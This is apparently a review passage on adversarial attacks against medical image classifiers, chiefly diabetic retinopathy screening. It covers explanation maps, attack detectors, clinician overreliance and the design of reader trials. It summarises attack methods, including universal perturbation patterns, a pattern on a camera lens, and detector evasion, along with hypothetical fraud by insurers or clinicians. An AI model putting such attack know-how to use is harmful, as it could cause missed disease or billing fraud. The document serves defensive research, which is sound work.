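Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, compared an ordinary DR network, which goes straight from the photograph to a diagnosis, with a hybrid that first looks for each type of lesion with a separate detector and then combines the findings. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, accuracy fell by 45% for the ordinary network and 0.6% for the hybrid.

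Shah's team made the attacked images from photographs of eyes with referable DR, so the lost accuracy means missed disease. But the team designed the images to fool a third network, so the figures measure how well an attack carries over to other software. An attack designed for the hybrid might reduce its accuracy by far more than 0.6%. Three of the nine researchers worked for IDx, the company behind IDx-DR.

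One alteration can also cause errors on many photographs. In *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Mukherjee, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) trained seven networks to assign the five DR grades and made one pattern of changes for each network. They measured agreement with clinicians' grades by quadratic kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The networks scored 0.81 to 0.86 on unaltered photographs and 0.06 to 0.44 on photographs altered with the patterns made for them.

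The patterns often worked on the other networks too, but unevenly. The pattern made for MobileNetV3 cut ResNet18's kappa to 0.03 but left RegNet's at 0.73. A black-box attacker would therefore need some luck in choosing a substitute network.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained each network on photographs carrying the pattern made for it, which raised its kappa on that pattern to between 0.75 and 0.85. The networks generally became more resistant to other patterns too, but EfficientNet-B0 still scored only 0.18 on the pattern made for ResNet18. A developer who tests a retrained network against only one attack could easily miss a failure like this.

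Retinal photographs may be easier to attack than everyday pictures. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe a study by Ma and colleagues in which smaller changes were enough to fool medical classifiers, including one that separated "no DR" from referable DR. Ma's team suggested that this happens because medical images have complex textures, which make a network sensitive to small changes in many places, and because medical teams often use very large networks designed for everyday pictures.

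### Who might have a motive

Finlayson and colleagues, whose argument Zbrzezny and Grzybowski summarise, give two hypothetical examples involving DR. An insurer that must pay for a procedure whenever a patient has DR could add noise to the photographs of borderline cases so that fewer patients qualify. An ophthalmologist who profits from the procedure could put a universal pattern on the camera lens so that an outside company's software labels every eye positive, without needing access to the clinic's computer records.

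Money is a plausible motive, since billing fraud already exists. But a dishonest clinic has easier methods than an adversarial image, such as submitting another patient's photograph or changing the report. The advantage of an adversarial image is that an auditor who opens the file sees the correct patient's eye. In the ophthalmologist's scheme, however, the auditor would also see a healthy retina labelled as diseased, so grading a few dozen photographs by hand would expose the fraud. The insurer's scheme would be harder to catch because human graders often disagree about borderline cases.

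Ma's team also doubted that attacks borrowed from everyday pictures are harmful in a medical sense, and they advised caution in using them to judge medical classifiers. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, argue that it would be unethical to use a vulnerable classifier in a clinic even if an attack is unlikely. That standard seems too strict, since it would rule out nearly every network in these studies, however much it helped patients. It is more sensible to compare the risk of an attack with the classifier's ordinary errors, which will be much more common in most clinics. The risk of an attack is greatest in autonomous screening.

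### What a map of an attacked prediction should show

A faithful map should highlight whatever changed the classifier's output, even if it looks like normal retina. If the attacker altered one region, the clinician should see a highlighted patch with no lesion in it. If the attacker altered the whole photograph slightly, there may be no particular region to highlight, and the map should show weak highlights scattered across the image.

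The map could also highlight real lesions. An attack that turns "mild" into "severe" might work by strengthening the network's response to a real microaneurysm. The map would then be faithful and plausible, but the grade would be wrong.

LIME has an additional problem because hiding a patch also removes the part of the attack inside it. The attacker usually makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, and filling the patch with its average colour, or with black or grey, erases this pattern. LIME's software hides about half of the patches in each copy of the image, so it mostly records how the classifier behaves when about half of the attack is missing.

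The effect on the map depends on how the attack works. Suppose an attack on an image of a healthy eye raises the probability of referable DR from 0.1 to 0.9, and each of 100 patches contributes equally. LIME would give every patch a weight of 0.008. These weights are faithful, but a display of the top five patches would highlight an arbitrary five. Software that stretched the colour scale to the map's own maximum would colour the entire image.

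Suppose an attack on the earlier photograph, with its two haemorrhages and 98 empty patches, lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, but only while at least 70 of the 100 patches are visible. About one random mask in 25,000 leaves that many visible, so the attack fails in nearly all of LIME's copies. LIME would still give each haemorrhage a weight of about 0.4 towards referable DR, as it did without an attack.

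This map doesn't explain the classifier's actual output of 0.1, but it might help the clinician by highlighting the lesions that the attack concealed. The benefit would depend on the display, because software that showed only the patches supporting "not referable" would leave out both haemorrhages.

Comparing the surrogate's prediction with the classifier's output could also help detect an attack. In this example the surrogate would predict about 1.1 for the full photograph, while the classifier returned 0.1. Developers could have the software flag gaps of that size. The two also differ on ordinary photographs, as in the earlier case where the surrogate predicted 1.1 and the classifier returned 0.9, so developers would first have to measure how large the gap usually is without an attack.

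### Whether LIME finds the altered region

Göpfert and colleagues tested LIME on attacks confined to one region of an image. From 112 everyday photographs, they made 608 altered versions that a network called Inception v3 labelled "wolf spider". In one version, they changed only one blossom in a picture of flowers. They measured how well the most important pixels according to each explanation method overlapped the altered region.

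LIME was best at locating the altered regions, with an average rank of 1.36 (1 is best, 3 is worst), compared with 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for a plain gradient map. But ranks don't measure how well the marked pixels overlapped with the altered regions, and all three methods also marked unaltered pixels. The comparison may also favour LIME because the altered regions were connected areas that followed the colours of the picture, as LIME's patches do, while the other methods select separate pixels.

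Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) got much worse results with audio in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. Their network detected singing from a spectrogram, an image of a recording with time on one axis and pitch on the other. LIME divided the spectrogram into 20 rectangles and used 8,192 samples, which had given stable explanations in an earlier check, so random sampling probably wasn't the main cause of the poor results.

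The researchers first drew visible shapes on spectrograms until the network wrongly detected singing, and LIME found the drawings. They then made much fainter attacks and used LIME to pick the three most important rectangles. To check these, they added only the parts of the attack inside those rectangles to the original spectrogram. This reproduced the wrong label in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on how they made the attack and whether it made the network detect singing or miss it. Choosing the three rectangles where the attack was strongest worked better almost every time.

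In another test, they changed the label by altering only one rectangle. LIME ranked that rectangle first in fewer than half of the recordings. The surrogate's fit, measured by R², did not help distinguish good explanations from bad ones. It was only slightly higher on average when LIME chose the right rectangle, and the ranges for right and wrong choices overlapped heavily.

Some of these misses may not be errors in LIME, because it explains everything that supports a label, including the original sound. A guitar passage that already resembled singing could matter more to the prediction than any one part of the attack. The explanation would then be reasonable, but it would not show an engineer where the attack was.

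The two studies are compatible, since LIME can beat two other methods and still miss many attacks. The audio results seem the better guide to faint attacks on retinal photographs, because those attacks usually cover the whole image. A LIME map with no suspicious patches is therefore poor evidence that the photograph is unaltered.

### Detecting attacks with software

Software can detect an attack by recognising that the explanation looks unusual, even without finding the altered region. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, reported high accuracy with this approach on small everyday pictures and handwritten digits. They used SHAP values (estimated Shapley values) for the inner layers of the network.

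Watson and Al Moubayed tried it on chest radiographs from a Boston hospital. Their classifier detected an enlarged heart with 82% accuracy. They attacked the classifier with two standard methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner (C&W). PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, which was inevitable because the attack kept changing each radiograph until the classifier misclassified it.

Watson and Al Moubayed calculated SHAP values for every pixel of the original and attacked radiographs, using a gradient-based method rather than LIME. The important pixels formed clusters in the chest on the originals but were scattered across the image on the attacked versions. They then trained several detectors to recognise this difference. Two, SHAP-Conv and SHAP-MLP, learned from SHAP values of both original and attacked radiographs. A third, SHAP-VAE, learned to reproduce the SHAP values of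 originals, so that a poor reproduction would indicate an attack.

The table gives the detectors' accuracy. Half of the radiographs were attacked, so guessing would score 50%. ML-LOO is an older method that also uses explanations. Kernel density checks whether the activity in the network's last hidden layer is unusual, without using explanations.

| Detector | C&W, trained on C&W | PGD, trained on PGD | C&W, trained on PGD | PGD, trained on C&W |
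|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-Conv | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP-MLP | 100% | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP-VAE | 85% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| ML-LOO | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% |
| Kernel density (no explanations) | 84% | 83% | 72% | 66% |

The perfect scores are misleading, because the same detectors did little better than guessing on an unfamiliar attack. A clinic won't know which attack to expect, so SHAP-VAE is the most useful of the five. Explanations helped it only slightly on familiar attacks, where it led kernel density by one to five percentage points, but it led by 14 to 22 points on unfamiliar ones.

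Scattered evidence doesn't reveal ordinary errors, however. Watson and Al Moubayed note that when the classifier misreads an unaltered radiograph, the SHAP values look much more like those of other unaltered radiographs than those of altered ones. A clinic using such a detector would still need another way to catch nearly all of its classifier's ordinary errors.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, detect attacks without using explanations. Their software adds a little random noise to the image and runs the classifier again. The noise barely changes the prediction for an unaltered image, but it disrupts an attack, so the prediction for an attacked image tends to return towards the correct label. If the prediction changes by more than a set threshold, the software reports an attack. In the linear example,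 random noise would leave the attack almost intact, so the method must be relying on something more fragile in real networks.

They tested three networks on a public collection of retinal photographs covering 46 conditions. The networks only separated healthy eyes from diseased ones, so the results aren't specific to DR. Across four kinds of attack, the software caught 82% to 98% of attacked photographs and raised false alarms on 2% to 6% of unaltered ones.

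Since Watson and Al Moubayed used chest radiographs, the two sets of results don't show which approach is better for the retina. The noise test is simpler because it needs only one extra run of the classifier, while a LIME map needs at least 1,000. LIME's masked copies could in principle serve the same purpose, because they also disrupt the attack, but they hide lesions as well, so the prediction may change even if the image hasn't been manipulated.

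False alarms would be a problem for either approach because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is adversarial. A detector that catches 93% of attacks and raises false alarms on 4.3% of other photographs, the average for one of the retinal networks, would raise about 44 alarms per 1,000 photographs, only one of them real. If SHAP-VAE were right 88% of the time on both attacked and unaltered images, it would raise about 121. A screening service could rephotograph 44 patients, but staff would soon stop believing the alarms.

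These detection rates may also be too optimistic, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it. Watson and Al Moubayed planned to study attacks that disturb the SHAP values as little as possible. Attackers can also make explanations misleading, so a normal-looking map doesn't rule out tampering with the photograph or the software.

### Whether clinicians notice an altered image

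Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts can easily catch attacks that add invisible noise, because the software's answer won't match what they see. They therefore studied attacks that are harder to catch, in which an image generator inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms or removed it from mammograms of patients with cancer.

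The altered mammograms made the diagnostic software misclassify 251 of the 363 cases (69.1%) it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer caused an error in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting them caused one in 209 of 319. Five breast radiologists, who had to decide whether each mammogram was real, identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They didn't make a diagnosis or see any explanation maps.

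The radiologists also doubted real mammograms. When Zhou's team showed them 100 images without revealing that all were real, two recognised about 90% as real, but others did much worse, and one recognised only 60%. Training didn't reliably help, and two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real mammograms after studying 100 of them beside their altered versions.

These alterations don't meet Göpfert and colleagues' definition of an adversarial image, because they change what a human should see. If the generator removes a tumour, "negative" is the right reading of the altered image, even though the patient has a tumour. A faithful explanation map would look normal too. If haemorrhages were added to a retinal photograph, the map would highlight them and give the clinician no reason to doubt the prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that radiologists can recognise a replaced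 image from the patient's history and earlier images, and an ophthalmologist could similarly compare the photograph with last year's.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw chest radiographs, aiming to change a classifier's answer but not a human reader's. The redrawn images looked almost the same as the originals. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, the area under the curve of three networks fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. For networks that classified many diseases at once, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49, slightly worse than chance.

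A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the test with many diseases. The first figure supports the idea that an attack can fool the classifier without fooling a human reader. The second gives weaker support, because in about a quarter of those images the generator may have changed something medically important, in which case the classifier wasn't necessarily wrong to change its answer. Some of the changed interpretations could also be ordinary inconsistency, since a clinician may read the same radiograph differently on another day. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that more radiologists need to repeat the assessment.

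A stable reading protects the patient only if the clinician acts on it. Pal's study measured how the clinician interpreted the images but didn't test whether the clinician would overrule a confident wrong label. In the ReVision study, ophthalmologists sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the software's output. If a clinician tends to defer to the software, an attack can succeed without changing how the clinician reads the image. Recording the clinician's own grade before showing the software's output would probably help.

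### What a map adds to the clinician's own reading

If an attack makes the classifier miss obvious disease, the map adds little, because a clinician who has seen haemorrhages all over the retina should refer the patient whatever the map looks like. The map may be more useful when the classifier raises a false alarm on a healthy eye, because it shows the clinician where to look. If the highlighted patches turn out to be normal retina under magnification, the clinician can reject the label with more confidence. However, bright patches can make people see disease that isn't there, as may have happened to the residents in the Mexican study.

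Manipulated predictions are hardest to catch in borderline cases. Suppose the only sign of disease is one microaneurysm, and an attack changes the classifier's output from "mild" to "no DR". A clinician who also misses the microaneurysm will agree with the classifier and get no warning. LIME might reveal the microaneurysm if the masks happened to disable the attack, but the microaneurysm's weight would probably be too small to stand out from the random weights on patches without lesions.

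A clinician cannot conclude from a strange map that someone has attacked the system. A few bright patches on empty retina could come from an attack, LIME's random sampling, a badly chosen fill for masked regions or a smudge on the lens. The patient's treatment doesn't depend on the cause, because a clinician who can see that a label is wrong should reject it in every case.

The cause matters much more to whoever runs the service, because a smudge only needs to be wiped off, while an attack could affect hundreds of other patients. To identify the cause, an engineer could compare the file with the original in the camera, add noise and run the classifier again, or rephotograph the eye with a different camera, which would also avoid any pattern on the first camera's lens. These checks test for tampering more directly than an explanation map does.

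## How to test explanations in a screening service

A screening service that uses assisted reading must decide whether to show its graders a map beside each predicted grade. It can't decide from earlier reader studies alone, because a map's effect depends on the software, the graders and the errors they encounter. The service can run its own reader study before launch, using only maps that have passed the technical checks for repeatability and faithfulness.

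### Reference grades

The trial has to count overrides of right and wrong predictions separately, so the service first needs to know which predictions are wrong. Retinal studies establish this in different ways. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* used reference grades from one ophthalmologist with over 15 years of experience, who didn't see the software's output. If the ophthalmologist overlooks a haemorrhage, the study counts a correct prediction as wrong.

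Using several readers reduces this risk. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a majority vote among three consultants, with eyes dropped from the analysis if all three disagreed. Dropping those eyes would be a mistake in a trial of maps, because graders most need help with difficult eyes. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, describes a better method. Two optometrists graded every photograph without seeing the software's result or each other's answers, and a senior retina specialist settled their disagreements.

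Specialist adjudicators need to grade every photograph in the trial, without seeing the prediction, the map or any grader's answer. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, which compared software with human graders in Thailand's national programme, used specialists to adjudicate only some of its photographs. For the others, when the software and the regional grader agreed on the severity, their grade became the reference. This saves a lot of work, but if both missed the same disease, both answers would count as correct. A trial of explanations can't take this shortcut, because the map is supposed to help graders catch those shared errors.

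### Three arms in random order

Each grader reads some photographs unaided, some with the predicted grade, and some with both the grade and the map. The difference between the last two arms is the effect of the map. The unaided arm provides a baseline for measuring overreliance. If graders accept 60% of the software's wrong predictions when they see them, but make the same mistake on 45% of those photographs when working alone, overreliance accounts for about 15 percentage points.

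The service divides the photographs into three sets with the same mix of grades and errors. A third of the graders read the first set unaided, the second with the classifier's grade, and the third with the grade and map. For the other graders, the sets rotate between these conditions, so every photograph is read under all three but nobody sees it twice. The software also randomises the order of the conditions for each grader, because people speed up with practice and later get tired.

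The answer form should allow more than "accept" and "reject". *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies built on this choice miss much of what clinicians do with software, such as ordering another test after doubtful advice. A retinal grader can ask for a new photograph or a second opinion. If either reveals missed disease, the grader has protected the patient without overriding the software, so the trial should count these requests separately.

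### Counting overrides in both directions

In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. Graders who see only the software's grade override 40% of the wrong predictions and 2% of the right ones. When they also see the map, they override 50% and 4%. With the map, graders make 10 more correct overrides but also 18 more wrong ones (2% of the 900 right predictions), so the number of wrong final decisions rises from 78 to 86. A report that gave only the correct overrides would make the map look like a success, because those rise by a quarter.

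This count gives equal weight to missed disease and needless referral. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the harms of these errors in DR as sharply unequal, because missing sight-threatening disease has irreversible consequences. That is fair for severe disease, but a missed moderate case may do less harm if the patient returns for screening next year, and needless referrals use up appointments that other patients need.

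To apply different weights, the service has to split the overrides by the label the grader rejected. Suppose 240 of the 1,000 patients have referable DR, roughly the share in the iPredict-DR trial, and the software misses 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms. The table shows four ways the same 10 correct and 18 wrong overrides could arise.

| Where the extra overrides fall | Change in missed disease | Change in needless referrals | When the map is better |
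|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all predictions | 0 | +8 | Never |
| Correct ones evenly, wrong ones all on healthy eyes | −4 | +12 | If one missed case outweighs 3 needless referrals |
| Correct ones all on missed disease, wrong ones all on healthy eyes | −10 | +18 | If one missed case outweighs 1.8 needless referrals |
| Correct ones evenly, half of the wrong ones on eyes with referable DR | +5 | +3 | Never |

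In the first row, the graders find four more of the cases that the software missed, but they also cancel four more referrals that patients needed. No choice of weights gives the map a net benefit in that row. In the second and third rows, most services would probably accept the extra referrals. The service should choose its weights before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick weights that favour the map.

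### How many readings the trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct overrides from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

readings of wrong predictions. With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 390. If one prediction in ten is wrong, graders have to make about 3,900 readings per arm to meet 390 wrong predictions. This is why the trial needs an enriched set, in which wrong predictions are more common than in the clinic.

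The trial also has to detect harm. By the same formula, detecting a rise in wrong overrides from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 readings of right predictions per arm. A set with 390 wrong and 1,140 right predictions needs 1,530 readings per arm, and about a quarter of its predictions are wrong. Raising that share further without adding readings would leave too few right predictions to measure the harm. At 15 seconds a reading, close to the unaided speed of the ophthalmologists in the BagNet study, three arms would take about 19 hours of grading instead of 49.

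Enrichment doesn't save the adjudicators any time, because they still have to grade about ten photographs to find each wrong prediction.

These numbers hold only if every reading is independent, which is never quite true. The 390 readings might come from 39 photographs, each read ten times in that arm. Graders tend to catch the same errors and miss the same ones, so ten readings of one photograph provide less information than single readings of ten photographs. A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per photograph and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 390 readings become about 1,090. Rotating the photographs through all the arms reduces the increase, because each photograph then serves as its own comparison. Graders also differ in how readily they override the classifier, so the service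 should run a small pilot to estimate how much results vary between photographs and between graders.

### How enrichment distorts the results

Accuracy in the enriched set can lead a service to the wrong decision. In the invented example, if 250 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, the map leads graders to make 25 more correct overrides and 15 more wrong ones, so they make 10 fewer errors. If only 100 are wrong, as in the clinic, the same override rates give 10 more correct overrides and 18 more wrong ones, so graders make 8 more errors. The service must therefore apply the trial's two override rates to its own numbers of right and wrong predictions.

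Both override rates may also be higher in the trial than in the clinic, because frequent errors keep graders suspicious. No retinal study seems to have measured this effect.

The comparison between arms should be less affected, because both assisted arms contain the same share of errors. If every override rate were half as high in the clinic, the map would still do net harm, adding 5 correct overrides and 9 wrong ones. But the rates may not all fall by the same proportion. A suspicious grader might use the map to catch a wrong grade, while a grader who rarely sees an error might glance at the same map and feel reassured. In that case the trial could overestimate the map's benefit.

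The service can check for this by adding a block of photographs in which only one prediction in ten is wrong. It would contain too few wrong predictions for a separate test, but many correct ones. If graders override correct predictions less often there than in the enriched blocks, they have probably become more trusting. The service should also tell graders that the trial contains more errors than usual. If it quoted the software's normal accuracy instead, they would soon notice the figure was false.

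### Referring uncertain predictions

Checking maps takes graders' time that a service could use for other safeguards, such as sending the predictions about which the software is least certain to a specialist. The simplest measure of certainty is the probability of the predicted label. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, instead ran a DR network many times on each photograph, with randomly chosen units switched off, and measured how much the output varied. When they set aside the most uncertain 20% of photographs, accuracy at detecting any DR rose from about 87% to 90% on the rest. Out of 100 photographs, the software would therefore make about 13 errors, with about 8 among the 80 it kept and 5 among the 20 set aside.

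That is roughly twice as many as a random 20% would contain. The patients benefit only if the specialist then grades those photographs correctly, which the study didn't test.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested a similar approach on two public collections, APTOS and DDR. On APTOS, deferring a fifth of the photographs removed all the missed cases of disease from the rest, but there were only three. DDR was a harder test. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) compared several warning signals on 640 photographs covering many retinal diseases. It counted a decision as unsafe if the software got the normal-or-abnormal label wrong or missed any disease. The table shows how many errors were in the fifth of photographs that each method deferred. Deferring a fifth at random would capture about 20%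 of errors.

| Test | Warning signal | Errors captured |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, any DR | Variation over repeated runs | About 5 of 13 per 100 photographs (38%) |
| Mardhani, trained and tested on DDR | Uncertainty of the prediction | 57 of 129 missed cases (44%) |
| Mardhani, trained on APTOS, tested on DDR | Uncertainty of the prediction | 97 of 616 missed cases (16%) |
| Sulman and colleagues | Lowest confidence | 68 of 229 unsafe decisions (30%) |
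| Sulman and colleagues | Uncertainty, image quality and a second network | 76 of 229 (33%) |
| Sulman and colleagues | The same, plus features of the explanation maps | 88 of 229 (38%) |

The third row is the most worrying. When the software was used on unfamiliar photographs, selecting predictions by uncertainty caught fewer missed cases than selecting them at random would have. A service that changes its cameras can't assume that most errors will still be among the uncertain predictions.

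The last row comes closest to a direct comparison with maps. Sulman and colleagues gave a program numbers describing each map, such as how concentrated it was and whether two networks' maps agreed, and the program estimated the risk that the decision was unsafe. The map features caught 12 more errors, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. The study didn't test whether maps help graders, since no clinician looked at them, and it didn't include LIME. One of the two kinds of map also located lesions worse than a random map did. Still, a service has little reason to expect that software can use the maps to identify unsafe predictions.

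More elaborate measures of uncertainty may not be worth the extra effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested several on over 242,000 photographs of three eye diseases. In all nine combinations of disease and model, plain confidence predicted errors better than the variation among five trained versions of the final layer. For DR, no method could leave more than 6.0% of the photographs to the software while keeping its error rate on them at 5%. A commercial product would probably do better, because the DR models tested were weak, with areas under the curve of only about 0.8. A service could start with the confidence scores its software already produces and check how many known errors received low scores.

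### Image-quality checks

Uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong on poor photographs. When Sulman and colleagues severely blurred their test images, 72% of the decisions were unsafe, yet the average predicted risk fell from 0.357 to 0.125. A separate quality check avoids this problem because it measures properties such as sharpness and brightness before the classifier runs.

The quality check was tested on six kinds of artificial damage to photographs. It cut the worst rate of unsafe decisions that the system accepted from 53.1% to 28.0% with the stronger classifier, and from 60.2% to 7.7% with the weaker one. The 28.0% rate came from photographs with very low contrast, which the check often passed. Real photographs have other faults, such as dust or a poorly aimed camera, so the service needs to test the check on its own rejected images. Even so, the evidence that the check offers protection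 is better than the evidence for explanation maps, and staff can retake a bad photograph while the patient is still there.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared uncertainty measures with networks trained to decide when to defer, using glaucoma rather than DR. On blurred or noisy photographs, most of the uncertainty measures worked better than the networks. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, none of the models classified glaucoma well enough for a test of deferral to make sense. A service with a new camera should first measure the classifier's accuracy on that camera's photographs, even if they are sharp.

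### Recording a human grade first

The grader could also record a grade before seeing the software's. The prediction then can't influence that first grade, and the service can automatically send disagreements between the two grades to a third reader.

In the earlier example, graders working alone made the same mistake on 45 of the software's 100 errors. They would disagree with the software on the other 55, which would go to the third reader. Graders who saw only the predicted grade overrode 40 errors. If graders working alone also disagreed with 5% of the 900 correct predictions, the third reader would examine 100 photographs per 1,000. The service would also lose any time that graders save by starting from the software's answer.

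There is little evidence for this safeguard. The ReVision study showed that recording a first grade is not enough if the same person can change it after seeing the software's answer. No retinal trial seems to have compared a compulsory first reading with showing the prediction immediately, so the service could test the compulsory reading in a fourth arm. The service should also count the third reader's time to keep the comparison with the map fair.

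### After launch

A reader study lasts a few days, but graders may change how they use the software over months or years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked such a change in a hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after the software was introduced. When the software flagged a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed a heatmap of the suspicious region. Radiologists rejected 30% of these flags at first, but 12% by the second year.

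This looks like growing overreliance, but the rejection rate alone can't prove it. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are wrong. The table shows two ways rejections could fall from 30 to 12.

| | Wrong flags rejected (of 15) | Right flags rejected (of 85) | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned which flags to trust | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Second year, if they stopped checking carefully | 3 | 9 | 21 |

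The study has no independently established diagnosis for each scan, so it can't distinguish between these cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest learning, excessive deference and institutional pressure as possible causes. The software's interface also changed over the period. Because every flag came with a heatmap, the study can't show whether the heatmaps contributed to the fall.

Follow-up scans give only limited evidence of whether a flag was correctly rejected. Among the few patients scanned again within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the software agreed that 65.4% had no clot and 30.8% had one. Some of those rejections may have been wrong, but a clot can also form or dissolve between scans, and doctors choose whom to scan again.

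Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Even after five years, some rejected half of the positive flags while others accepted nearly all of them. A retinal service should therefore monitor each grader as well as the overall rate, and it has to keep adjudicating photographs after launch. With the invented map, graders would override 86 of every 1,000 predictions and accept 914. Adjudicators could grade all 86 overrides and a random 300 of the accepted predictions. Those 300 would contain about 16 errors, enough to estimate the share of errors that graders catch to within about ten percentage points either way. To detect a fall from 50% to 40%, the service would have to combine several batches.

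The service could also hide the map on a randomly chosen tenth of photographs. New cameras, software updates and growing experience would affect photographs with and without maps alike, so comparing adjudicated overrides between the two groups would show whether the map was still helping.
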